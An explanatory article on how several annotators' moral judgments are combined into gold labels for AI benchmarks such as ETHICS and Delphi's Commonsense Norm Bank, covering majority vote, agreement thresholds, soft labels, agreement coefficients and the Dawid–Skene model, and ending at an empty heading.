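# Turning crowd moral judgments into ground-truth labels

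## How several people's moral answers become one label

A moral judgment dataset is a collection of short descriptions of things people do, each with an answer to a question such as whether the act was wrong. Developers train AI models on these datasets, and researchers test models by counting how often their answers match those in the dataset. The answers come from people called annotators, who may be paid crowd workers, the researchers' students, or voters on an internet forum.

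Several annotators usually judge each item because any one of them may misread it, and they often disagree on moral questions. A dataset with one correct answer per item, called the gold label, therefore needs a rule for combining their answers into one. When is it justified to combine them, and what are the drawbacks?

In an invented example, someone promises to help a friend move house, then cancels to attend a sister's concert. Five annotators judge whether cancelling was wrong. Three answer "wrong" and two answer "not wrong".

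### Four ways to record the five answers

The most common rule is majority vote, which makes the most frequent answer the gold label. Here that gives "wrong", and the published file looks the same as if all five had condemned the act. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, not just moral ones. Of those that had several labels per item to merge, 34% reported majority voting, 14% had a skilled annotator settle each case by hand, and 46% did not make clear how they had merged the labels. The sample leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences, so general practice is probably worse.

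A stricter rule sets an agreement threshold, the share of annotators who must give the same answer for an item to stay in the dataset. With a threshold of four in five, the promise drops out. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) applied a similar filter to MoralChoice, a set of dilemmas that each offer two actions. It kept only the scenarios where annotators agreed that exactly one action broke the moral rule at issue.

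An agreement threshold is a crude way to filter out contested items when panels are small. If the population splits 60 to 40 on the promise and annotators are drawn from it at random, about 42% of five-person panels will still reach four-in-five agreement on one side or the other, and the item will be kept as though it were a clear case. In roughly a fifth of those panels, the label will reflect the minority's view.

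Dataset makers can also keep the proportions by using a soft label, which records the share of annotators who gave each answer. The promise would then be labeled 0.6 "wrong" and 0.4 "not wrong". *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) does this with verdicts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where users describe a personal conflict and commenters say who was at fault. Earlier work had typically reduced each thread to one verdict, taken from the most upvoted comment or the majority. The paper's dataset keeps the full distribution of judgments for 22,451 posts and gives each post a consensus level from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (unanimity); on this scale, the promise would score 0.6.

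The fullest record is annotator-level data, which keeps one row for every answer. The promise takes up five rows, each with the item, an identifier for the annotator and what that annotator said. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, work with data in this form: 35,108 tweets, most of them with three or four annotations, from a pool of 23 annotators. (Their annotators said which moral concerns a tweet expresses, such as care or loyalty, and gave no verdict on anyone's conduct.)

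Anyone with the individual annotations can compute the soft label, apply a threshold or take the majority, but nobody can recover each person's answers from the result. A soft label of 0.6, for example, doesn't show whether the two people who excused this broken promise also excused every other one in the dataset, which would suggest a settled outlook rather than a lapse. For this reason, Basile (2020) argues in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* that dataset makers should always publish the individual annotations. This proposal is part of perspectivism, the view that datasets and models should preserve annotators' differing judgments where these are legitimate. It remains a minority practice, and Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, still describe aggregation into one label as the dominant paradigm.

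### What a model scores for answering "not wrong"

Now put the item to a model, which answers flatly that cancelling was not wrong. Its score depends on the record.

| Record | What it holds for the promise | Model answers "not wrong" | Model answers "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "wrong" | 0 points out of 1 | 1 point out of 1 |
| Threshold of four in five | nothing | no score | no score |
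| Soft label | 0.6 "wrong", 0.4 "not wrong" | distance 1.2 | distance 0.8 |
| Annotator-level data | five rows | error rate 0.6 | error rate 0.4 |

The last two measures come from LeWiDi-2025, a public competition in predicting how annotators disagree (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). For soft labels on yes-or-no questions, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, which *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper from one of the competing teams, defines as the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and recorded shares. A model that puts 0 on "wrong" and 1 on "not wrong", when the recorded shares are 0.6 and 0.4, has a distance of |0 − 0.6| + |1 − 0.4| = 1.2. Lower is better, and the worst possible value is 2. For annotator-level data, the model has to predict each of the five annotators' answers, and the error rate is the share it gets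 wrong. A model that predicts "not wrong" for everybody misses three of the five, so its error rate is 0.6.

Under majority vote, the gap in error between the two flat verdicts on the promise is as large as it would be for an unprovoked assault that everyone condemns. Under a soft label the gap shrinks, with errors of 1.2 and 0.8 compared with 2 and 0 for a unanimous item. Only a model that predicts the 60–40 split itself reaches zero. An agreement threshold removes contested items, so a model could reverse its verdict on all of them without changing its score. A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show how the model handles contested cases.

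The soft label may still be the wrong target. If the fifth annotator misread the scenario and thought the friend had called off the move, 0.4 overstates the real opposition, and a model that learns to reproduce it is partly learning a mistake. How much weight the minority share deserves depends on why those annotators chose that answer.

### Measuring how far annotators agree

Dataset makers often publish a single figure for agreement. The simplest is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same answer. This figure can mislead badly because people answering at random would still agree some of the time, and very often if one answer were much more common than the other. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) repeats a standard illustration. If two annotators label items at random, each giving one label 95% of the time and the other 5%,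 they will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items. An observed agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance.

Agreement coefficients correct for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is the amount by which it did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. Artstein and Poesio give an example with 100 items, and the same numbers work for moral labels. Suppose two annotators both say "wrong" on 20 items, both say "not wrong" on 50, and differ on the remaining 30. Observed agreement is 0.70. One annotator said "wrong" on 30% of the items and the other on 40%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.3 ×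 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means that 70% agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa needs both annotators to have labelled every item, which rarely happens in a crowdsourced project. Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement and takes any number of annotators. It works from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

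The five annotators who judged the promise form ten pairs. Three pairs agree on "wrong" and one agrees on "not wrong", so the other six disagree, and the item's observed disagreement is 0.6. In a large dataset where every item split three to two and the two answers were equally common overall, chance disagreement would be 0.5 and alpha would be 1 − 0.6/0.5 = −0.2. Alpha can also give some disagreements more weight than others, which matters when annotators answer on a scale. A third coefficient, Fleiss's kappa, uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but averages agreement over pairs of annotators drawn from a larger group.

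Krippendorff's convention treats an agreement score of 0.8 as reliable and 0.667 to 0.8 as good only for tentative conclusions, but Klie and colleagues point out that all such boundaries are arbitrary and lack a theoretical foundation. Moral datasets fall on both sides of them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge 500 items that the researchers had picked for being short and clear from ETHICS, a widely used benchmark of short moral scenarios. Pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.755. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) asked three annotators which action was preferable in each of 100 everyday dilemmas, and one pair agreed on 65% of the items, with a kappa of only 0.30.

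### What a low coefficient leaves open

A value of 0.30 does not by itself show that the work was bad or that morality is subjective.

Annotator error and real disagreement can produce the same kappa, as two invented datasets show. In both, "wrong" and "not wrong" are equally common, so chance agreement is 0.5. In the careless dataset, everyone holds the same view of every act, but each annotator independently mislabels one act in five. Two annotators agree when both label an act correctly or both mislabel it, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. In the divided dataset, nobody mislabels anything, but people are unanimous about only 36% of the acts and evenly split over the other 64%. Two annotators agree on all of the unanimous acts and, on average, half of the split ones, which is again 68%, so kappa is 0.36 in both datasets.

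The careless and divided datasets would have the same published coefficient, but majority vote works well only on the careless one, where five annotators will recover the shared view on about 94% of the items. In the divided dataset, nearly two thirds of the items are split, and majority vote gives each of these a gold label that depends on who happened to be on the panel.

Annotators' answers can differ because of label errors or label variation. A label error is an answer that the annotator would withdraw on noticing a slip, a misreading or a lapse of attention. Label variation is the disagreement that remains when annotators have understood the item and answered with care. (Frenda and colleagues use "label variation" for both.) In the example above, the votes on individual items would be enough to distinguish careless errors from real disagreement, because random slips are scattered across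 the dataset, while real disagreement is concentrated on particular acts. But errors can also be concentrated on one item. If a scenario is so badly worded that half of the annotators misunderstand it, the votes look the same as they would in a real moral disagreement.

Basile makes the same point with a simulation in which ten artificial annotators from two backgrounds label 1,000 items. The difficulty setting controls how likely annotators are to make a mistake, and the subjectivity setting controls the share of items whose answer depends on background. A classifier trained and tested on the majority labels becomes less accurate as difficulty rises, but this relationship weakens as subjectivity increases. The relationship is clear again when Basile trains and tests a separate classifier on each annotator's own answers. Because the data are synthetic and the experiment tracks classifier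 accuracy rather than an agreement coefficient, it illustrates the confusion between difficulty and subjectivity more than it measures it.

A single agreement coefficient can also hide poor agreement on some kinds of items. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, reports a study in which four annotators rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for replies that tried to answer the question, but it was 0.097, hardly above chance, for evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The overall value stayed high because annotators could easily tell the evasive replies from the direct ones. In the same way, a moral dataset that mixes assaults with broken promises could have a high overall coefficient even if annotators disagreed about nearly every promise.

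Comparisons within a dataset are more informative. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, the same three annotators read the same 100 dilemmas, and their Fleiss's kappa was only 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable but 0.92 on what would be best for the person described. General carelessness is therefore a poor explanation of the low figures. The authors attribute them to the moral ambiguity of the items, which seems more likely, though some of the gap could come from the first question being vaguer.

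### Two claims behind the same word

Suppose the file records "wrong" as the combined label for the promise. Whoever publishes that label may be claiming that most of the people asked judge the act wrong, or that the act is wrong, and the file would contain the same word in either case.

The claim about people is empirical. It is true of the five annotators but might well not hold more widely, and asking more people would test that. If only 40% of the public condemned the cancellation, a random panel of five would still return a majority for "wrong" about 32% of the time. On this reading, the two dissenters made no mistake, since they accurately reported their own minority view.

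If the label is read as a claim about the act, it implies that the dissenters and everyone who agrees with them are wrong. Collecting more votes does not settle that claim, because a large majority can be mistaken. Artstein and Poesio make a similar point about annotation in general, noting that two observers may share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong. Agreement shows that annotators apply a question consistently, but it does not establish that their shared answer is correct. Basile argues that in subjective tasks, such as judging offensiveness, annotators who differ in opinion are all correct. Both this view and the one it opposes are philosophical positions, and a published file of labels cannot be used to decide between them.

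Some researchers say which claim they intend. Machidon and colleagues use the majority label as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". They also gave annotators everyday scenarios and asked those who judged an act wrong to choose their reasons from a list of ten principles, including harm, promise-keeping and justice. The sets of reasons overlapped by only 0.42 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. So the three annotators who voted against cancelling on the friend may not have made the same judgment. One may object to the broken promise and another to leaving the friend alone with the boxes, and they could disagree if the friend had plenty of other help.

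The ambiguity also affects the score of the model that answered "not wrong". If its answer is treated as a prediction of what most of these five people would say, it is false, and a grader can mark it incorrect without relying on a moral theory. But the question in a benchmark is normally whether the act was wrong, and two of the five annotators gave the same answer as the model. Counting that answer as an error requires a reason to think the other three were right.

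## What dataset documentation shows about filtering for agreement

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tried to exclude all cases like the broken promise from ETHICS, the benchmark from which Machidon and colleagues took their 500 items. Their paper, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, describes more than 130,000 examples in five parts: commonsense morality, justice, deontology (here, the duties that come with requests and roles), virtue ethics and utilitarianism. They wanted to test widely shared judgments, so they selected for agreement when choosing topics, instructing writers and checking labels. They give enough detail to estimate how much disagreement those steps would leave.

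### How ETHICS got its labels

For the commonsense part, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote about 10,000 scenarios of one or two sentences. The workers had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers gave them many examples. Each worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They also assumed ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though the narrator could be a firefighter.

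Other workers then relabelled the examples under rules that differed between parts. The last column below gives the chance that an item would be kept if the population were evenly split on it, assuming annotators answer independently.

| Part of ETHICS | Annotators per item | Rule for keeping it | Chance for an evenly split item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short commonsense, justice, deontology | 5 | at least 4 agree | 37.5% |
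| Virtue traits | 3 | all 3 agree | 25% |
| Utilitarian rankings | 7 | a majority accepts the writer's order | 50% for a single comparison |
| Long commonsense (forum posts) | at least 100 votes | at least 95% for one verdict | practically zero |

The virtue rule, which requires all three annotators to agree, is stricter than requiring four out of five, but it also discards more good items. If 90% of people agree that a trait fits a scenario, all three annotators will agree 73% of the time, whereas at least four out of five will agree 92% of the time.

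The roughly 11,000 long scenarios come from r/AmITheAsshole. For each verdict, Hendrycks and colleagues added up the upvotes on every comment that clearly gave it. They dropped highly sexual or political posts. Their 95% agreement threshold would be extremely strict if each post had exactly 100 independent votes. A post that splits readers 90/10 would pass about 6% of the time, and one that splits them 80/20 would pass about twice in 100,000 times. But forum votes are not independent. Readers upvote comments that somebody has already written, often with an argument attached, and one reader can upvote several comments. A 95% majority on the forum is therefore weaker evidence of consensus than agreement among 95 of 100 people who answered separately.

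Writers of the short scenarios had to produce acts that were "clearly wrong" or "not clearly wrong", which is a different distinction from wrong or not wrong. Someone who thinks it was a bit wrong to cancel on the friend might still agree that it was not *clearly* wrong. Five annotators could split three to two on whether it was wrong and still agree unanimously that it was not clearly wrong. If the relabelling used the writers' terms, the promise scenario could pass the threshold with a label that most people would reject as an answer to "was this wrong?". The distinction is easy to lose, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves shortened the labels to "wrong" and "not wrong" when they prompted the language model GPT-3.

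### What a four-in-five threshold lets through

Let *p* be the share of the population that would call an act wrong. If five annotators answer independently, the chance that at least four say "wrong" is p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p). If four matching votes for either answer are enough to keep an item, the chance of keeping it is this expression plus the same one with *p* and 1 − *p* swapped. For a 60/40 item, that is 0.337 + 0.087, or the 42% mentioned earlier.

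Hendrycks and colleagues write that they kept an example if at least four of the five "agreed". That could mean they agreed with one another or with the label the writer intended. The second reading is stricter, because four matching answers would keep an example only if they also matched the intended label. The table shows both readings.

| Population split | Kept if either answer may win | Kept if annotators must match a writer who holds the majority view | Kept if annotators must match a writer who holds the minority view |
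|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 37.5% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| 60/40 | 42% | 34% | 9% |
| 70/30 | 56% | 53% | 3% |
| 80/20 | 74% | 74% | 0.7% |
| 90/10 | 92% | 92% | 0.05% |

(At 50/50 there is no majority, so the last two columns are the same.)

The threshold is not very selective if agreement on either answer counts. An item that 90% of people agree on is only about two and a half times as likely to be kept as one that splits them 50/50. An item that splits them 60/40 is hardly more likely to be kept than a 50/50 one.

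These are survival rates. The share of contested items in the finished dataset also depends on what the writers submitted. Suppose half of the submitted scenarios split people 60/40 and the other half split them 95/5. The threshold keeps 42% of the contested half and 98% of the clear half, so about 30% of the finished dataset is contested. If only a tenth of the submissions are contested, the share is under 5%. The filter lowers the contested share in both cases, but the instructions given to the writers make the larger difference.

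Under the matching rule, the writer acts as a sixth annotator who has to agree with most of the other five. If writers come from the same population as annotators, 60% of them will hold the majority view of a 60/40 item, and the item's chance of surviving the filter is 0.6 × 34% + 0.4 × 9%, or about 24%. About 20% of the dataset made from the half-contested pool would then be contested, instead of 30%. The matching rule also cuts the share of surviving 60/40 items labeled with the minority's answer from about a fifth to about 15%.

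ETHICS was probably closer to the favourable end of these calculations, because its makers worked hard to get clear scenarios. But Hendrycks and colleagues report only the number of examples left after cleaning, so readers cannot tell whether the threshold removed a few items or a large part of what the writers submitted.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) document a more recent dataset more fully in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. The pairs are experimental materials for locating the parts of a language model that produce moral verdicts, not a benchmark. Five annotators, who did not know what results the researchers expected, chose the better phrase in each pair and rated how far the difference was a matter of morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics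 or evidence. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the intended phrase and at least four identified the intended kind of standard. A moral pair also needed a median moral rating of at least 2 out of 3. The researchers fixed these rules before collecting any ratings.

The researchers kept 227 of 242 pairs, including 80 of the 89 written as moral. A rule with that many conditions would have rejected far more if many of the pairs had been contested. A pair that splits people 70/30 in favour of the intended answer, for example, would fail the first condition nearly half the time. The low rejection rate therefore suggests that most of the pairs were clear before filtering. ETHICS may have had a similar rate, but its published counts are not enough to tell.

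All of this arithmetic applies to the population the annotators come from. If an act divides the public 60/40 but the workers on one website 90/10, it will pass 92% of the time. Adding more workers from that website would not help.

### Checking the labels with other annotators

One way to check for this problem is to have a different group of people relabel the surviving items. ETHICS draws its annotations from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking workers in India relabel each short commonsense scenario in the test set, then took the majority answer and broke ties at random. These new labels matched the ETHICS labels on 93.9% of the scenarios.

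Hendrycks and colleagues call this figure both an agreement rate and the Indian annotators' "accuracy". Calling it accuracy implies that the original annotators were right wherever the two groups differed. They suspect that idioms and other misunderstandings explain many of the mismatches, which is plausible, but they did not go back to the annotators to check.

A majority vote of ten also hides a good deal of individual disagreement. If each Indian annotator had independently had a 74% chance of agreeing with the ETHICS label on every scenario, the majority would still have matched the label on about 94% of scenarios. Real agreement rates would vary across annotators and scenarios, and the individual rate may have been much higher, but readers cannot tell from the published figure.

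Similarly, the 88% pairwise agreement that Machidon and colleagues found on their ETHICS items doesn't show how disagreement was spread across the items. It could come from a 94/6 split on every item, or from unanimity on 76% of the items and an even split on the rest.

The "hard" test set in ETHICS deserves more suspicion than the rest of the dataset. It was made by adversarial filtration. The researchers trained two small models on part of the data, measured their errors on the remainder, repeated this with different splits and put the examples with the largest errors into the hard set. This removes items that a model can answer from superficial cues. But a model is also likely to miss an item whose label is mistaken, or on which the small panel happened to favour the minority view, so any such items that survived relabelling should be more common in the hard set. Hendrycks and colleagues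 report an additional round of consensus cleaning for the ordinary test set but mention none for the hard one. RoBERTa-large, which they trained, scored 90.4% on the ordinary commonsense test and 63.4% on the hard one. Most of that drop may well come from removing the cues, as intended, but some of it could come from bad labels.

### Merging datasets that asked different questions

Agreement thresholds become harder to trace when someone pools several datasets. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi to give moral verdicts on short descriptions such as "helping a friend spread fake news". They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they compiled from 1.7 million judgments in existing datasets. They kept the crowdworkers' judgments unchanged but reformatted them all as queries with answers.

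| Source | What the workers had done | Label in the Norm Bank | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations and rated the actions | positive, discretionary or negative; yes or no for statements of a rule | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | wrote a moral and an immoral action for the same situation | good for the first, bad for the second | 144,000 |
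| Social Bias Inference Corpus | rated online posts as offensive or lewd | posting it is bad if so, good if not | 28,242 |
| ETHICS, short commonsense scenarios | judged whether an act was wrong | the ETHICS label | 20,948 |

The remaining 28,296 entries compare two situations and come from Scruples, another dataset built on forum posts.

Social Chemistry 101, which supplies about 87% of the collection, was built quite differently from ETHICS. Its makers collected 104,000 situations from forums, an advice column and a corpus of short stories, and asked workers to write rules of thumb about them. A rule combines a judgment ("it's rude") with an action ("running the blender at 5am"). Workers then rated the rules on a set of attributes, including whether the action was good, bad or up to the individual. Jiang and colleagues report 292,000 rules and 365,000 sets of attributes, or 1.25 sets per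 rule. If every rule has at least one set, then at least three quarters have exactly one. Those rules have only one person's rating, so agreement can't be calculated for them.

Each story in Moral Stories starts from a rule in Social Chemistry. A worker wrote a short story around the rule, including one action that follows it and one that breaks it. In the Norm Bank, the label comes from the action's role in the story, so an action is labeled bad because its writer had to produce one that breaks the rule. This is a sensible way to get matched pairs, and the contrast within a story is probably clear in most cases. But the label records only that the action breaks a particular rule, and an action can break a rule without being wrong on balance.

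The promise to help a friend move could therefore reach the Norm Bank by several routes. In ETHICS, the writers' instructions or the threshold would probably have excluded it. In Social Chemistry, one worker might have written "it's wrong to cancel on a friend who is counting on you", which would give the Norm Bank a negative judgment. In Moral Stories, cancelling would be bad by construction under the rule "you should keep your promises", but could be good in a different story under the rule "you should support your family". A model trained on the merged collection receives all these entries as the same kind of verdict. Jiang and colleagues describe the sources without giving an agreement rule for any of them, and the four-in-five threshold that Hendrycks and colleagues report covers only about 1% of the collection's entries.

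The figure of 1.7 million also overstates how many judgments people made. Jiang and colleagues rewrote each judgment as a statement, as a question, and with the situation or the intention added. Each action in Moral Stories appears in six forms, so 144,000 entries correspond to 24,000 actions. They also reversed the rules from Social Chemistry semi-automatically. "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" became an entry with the answer yes, and "it's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" became one with the answer no. The rewriting makes a model less sensitive to phrasing, as intended, but adds no evidence about what people think. If the original worker held an unusual view, the collection repeats it several times.

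### Delphi's 92.8%

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time" on unseen examples from the Norm Bank. They measured its performance in several ways, and the scores differed. For descriptions of conduct, Delphi chose the right one of three labels (positive, discretionary or negative) 80.4% of the time. When they merged positive with discretionary, so that Delphi only had to judge whether the act was bad, the score rose to 93.5%. Always giving the more common of the two answers would have scored 66.1%.

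About two thirds of Delphi's errors on the three-way test were confusions between "good" and "up to you". Jiang and colleagues merged the two because the boundary is often unclear, giving the example of eating apples, which is fine but hardly morally praiseworthy. Their reason is fair, but "discretionary" was the only label that let a worker say that a choice belongs to the person making it, and the higher score after merging doesn't measure whether the model recognises such choices.

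The 92.8% seems to come from yet another measure. Delphi also writes short answers in its own words, such as "it's rude", and Jiang and colleagues asked three crowdworkers whether each answer was plausible and took the majority vote. Delphi scored 91.2% on descriptions of conduct and 94.3% on yes-or-no statements, which average 92.8% after rounding. The overall figures for GPT-3 with examples in its prompt follow the same pattern. So a majority vote decided whether the model was right, in addition to whatever procedure had produced the original labels. A plausible answer also need not match the one in the dataset, since evaluators might accept both "it's rude" and "it's understandable" for a contested act.

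*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the later journal article by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, keeps the number but changes the claim. It says that Delphi's predictions "match the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers", whom it describes as mainly educated, white and American. This describes the data better because it no longer equates the workers' opinions with the correct answer. It fits the plausibility ratings less well, if the number does come from them. Critics of Delphi have also disputed whether averaging people's opinions can support moral verdicts at all.

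Jiang and colleagues also report that GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 79.5% without examples, and they take such results as evidence that general-purpose models had only a limited moral sense. But Delphi's training could explain at least part of its lead, because it had trained on entries from the same sources, with the same conventions about when to answer "it's okay" and when "it's good". It reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, about 1,400. A model might learn a dataset's conventions from so few examples, but it is unlikely to learn much morality from them.

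### How the same labels spread

These choices matter beyond the original datasets. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets and traced most of them to ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry 101. They describe this share as the vast majority, though their table places 27 of the 45 in the group of datasets that derive from one another. That group includes benchmarks such as MMLU and TrustLLM, which test language models on many subjects besides morality. The three original datasets all rely mainly on Reddit and crowdworkers.

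Good results on three benchmarks that reuse earlier data in this way may not be three independent pieces of evidence, because the scenarios, the labels or both could come from the same workers and have been filtered by the same rule. Clausen and colleagues record the sources of the scenarios and the labels separately, which helps because a dataset can reuse one and replace the other. Reuse can also hide the original restrictions, so someone who finds an ETHICS item in a larger benchmark may never learn that ETHICS excluded dilemmas, or that "not wrong" originally meant "not clearly wrong".

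Datasets also often have little documentation of what their labels are supposed to represent. Clausen and colleagues looked for a statement of the moral theory behind each dataset, accepting even a single sentence as an explanation. They found nine datasets with a theory that was named but not explained, and eight more with no theory specified. For three datasets, they could not establish whether the labels were meant to describe people's opinions or to identify what is right.

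### What a filtered test can and cannot measure

There is a good case for filtering when the aim is to test basic competence. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their BERT-base model assigned a 55% probability of clear wrongdoing when the narrator advised "Lauren" to be sterilised to improve the gene pool, but 46% when her name was "Ruth". Hardly anyone would defend that advice under either name, so the drop below 50% is plainly a fault in the model. If the act had been contested, the same drop might have looked like reasonable uncertainty.

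Filtering also makes high scores more meaningful. Suppose a model always gives the population's majority answer, and half of the scenarios in the pool split people 60/40 and half 95/5. If every item stays in and the gold label is the majority of five annotators, the model scores about 84%, because many panels happen to favour the minority answer. With a four-in-five threshold it scores about 94%, or about 99% if only a tenth of the pool is contested. Without the filter, a developer could not easily tell whether a model at 84% had poor judgment or had reached the limit set by the labels.

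But the score covers only the cases left after filtering, and a model that does well on clear cases may not do well on the others. Hendrycks and colleagues tested one version of this problem by checking whether a model's confidence could distinguish about 1,000 forum posts with nearly even votes (50% agreement, plus or minus 10 points) from clear ones. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the model is less certain about a randomly chosen split post than about a randomly chosen clear one. Random guessing would give 50%. BERT-large reached 58%, RoBERTa-large 69% and ALBERT-xxlarge 56%.

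All three models had scored between 85% and 90% on the ordinary commonsense test, where people agreed on the verdict, yet they were poor at detecting disagreement. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had trained them on filtered examples that each had a definite answer, and this training did not reward uncertainty. The models date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of what newer systems can do, but they do show that a model can be accurate on clear cases without being able to detect disagreement.

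Hendrycks and colleagues published the split posts without labels. This avoids inventing a right answer, but it also means that nobody can use the posts to score a model's verdicts. Someone who asks an AI model for moral advice is more likely to be unsure about a cancelled promise than about kicking a dog, so contested cases may well be more common among real questions than in the datasets.

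## Statistical models that treat disagreement as error

ETHICS tries to exclude contested items. Another approach is to keep every item, assume that each has one correct answer, and use a statistical model to infer that answer from the pattern of votes. Klie and colleagues found only three published datasets that reported using this approach. But majority vote relies on a simpler version of the same assumptions, and researchers have started to apply the full models to moral judgments made by AI systems.

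### When a majority finds the right answer

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that gives a reason to trust a majority. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct whatever the voters think. It also assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows.

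With five voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, a majority of 25 about 85%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding judges makes the majority less accurate.

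Annotators who never meet can still make the same mistake for the same reason, such as a misleading sentence in the scenario, so their errors may not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls these shared influences common causes, and sets out a later version of the theorem that allows for them. Suppose that three quarters of scenarios are easy and each annotator judges them correctly 70% of the time, while the rest are misleading and each annotator judges them correctly only 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, and the majority of five annotators is right 67% of the time, almost as often as before. But the majority of a very large crowd would get nearly all the easy scenarios right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it could never be right more than 75% of the time.

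The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. The encyclopedia notes that the existence and nature of moral facts are controversial.

### Dawid and Skene's model

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are equally accurate, but annotators differ in accuracy. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, it can be best to accept the first annotator's answer even when the other two agree on a different one. The first annotator's answer has odds of 19 to 1 in its favour, and the other two together have odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the first annotator is right with a probability of about 78%.

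This calculation requires knowing how reliable each person is, which normally means checking their answers against the correct ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without knowing the correct answers. They applied the method to patient records, where observers make mistakes in recording facts.

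The model gives each item a hidden true label. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, which for a yes-or-no question holds the chance of answering "wrong" or "not wrong" when the true label is "wrong", and the same two chances when it is "not wrong". The procedure starts with a guess at the true labels and then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's confusion matrix, and how common each true label is, as if the current guesses were right.
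2. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to annotators who now look reliable.

This is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure". Here is one round for three invented annotators, starting from the vote shares.

| Item | A | B | C | Probability of "wrong" at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
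| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | not wrong | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 3 | not wrong | not wrong | wrong | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 4 | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The starting probabilities add up to 2, so the expected number of truly wrong items is two out of four. A answered "wrong" on items 1 and 2, whose probabilities add up to 1.67, so A's estimated chance of recognising a wrong act is 1.67/2, or 0.83. C answered "wrong" on items 1 and 3, whose probabilities add up to 1.33, so C's estimated chance is 0.67. The table is symmetrical, so the same estimates apply to recognising acts that are not wrong, and B's estimates are identical to A's.

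The second step applies these estimates to item 2, where A and B said "wrong" and C said "not wrong". Both labels are equally common, so their prior probabilities cancel:

- If the act is wrong, the chance of these answers is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33 = 0.231.
- If it is not wrong, the chance is 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67 = 0.019.

(The products use unrounded values.) The new probability of "wrong" is 0.231 / (0.231 + 0.019), or 0.93. Using the new probabilities, the reliability estimates become 0.95 for A and B and 0.53 for C. With more rounds, the estimates for A and B approach 1 and the estimate for C approaches 0.5, where C's answers carry no weight.

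C lost because A and B agreed, and nothing outside the table shows that C was careless. For this reason, *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels". *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) explains that the best possible weighting uses the same formula as Dawid and Skene's, but takes its error rates from known correct answers, while Dawid and Skene's has to infer them. Mathematicians later proved that this inference can succeed under certain conditions, but their proofs assume that the data came from a process like the one in the model.

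### MACE and annotators who guess

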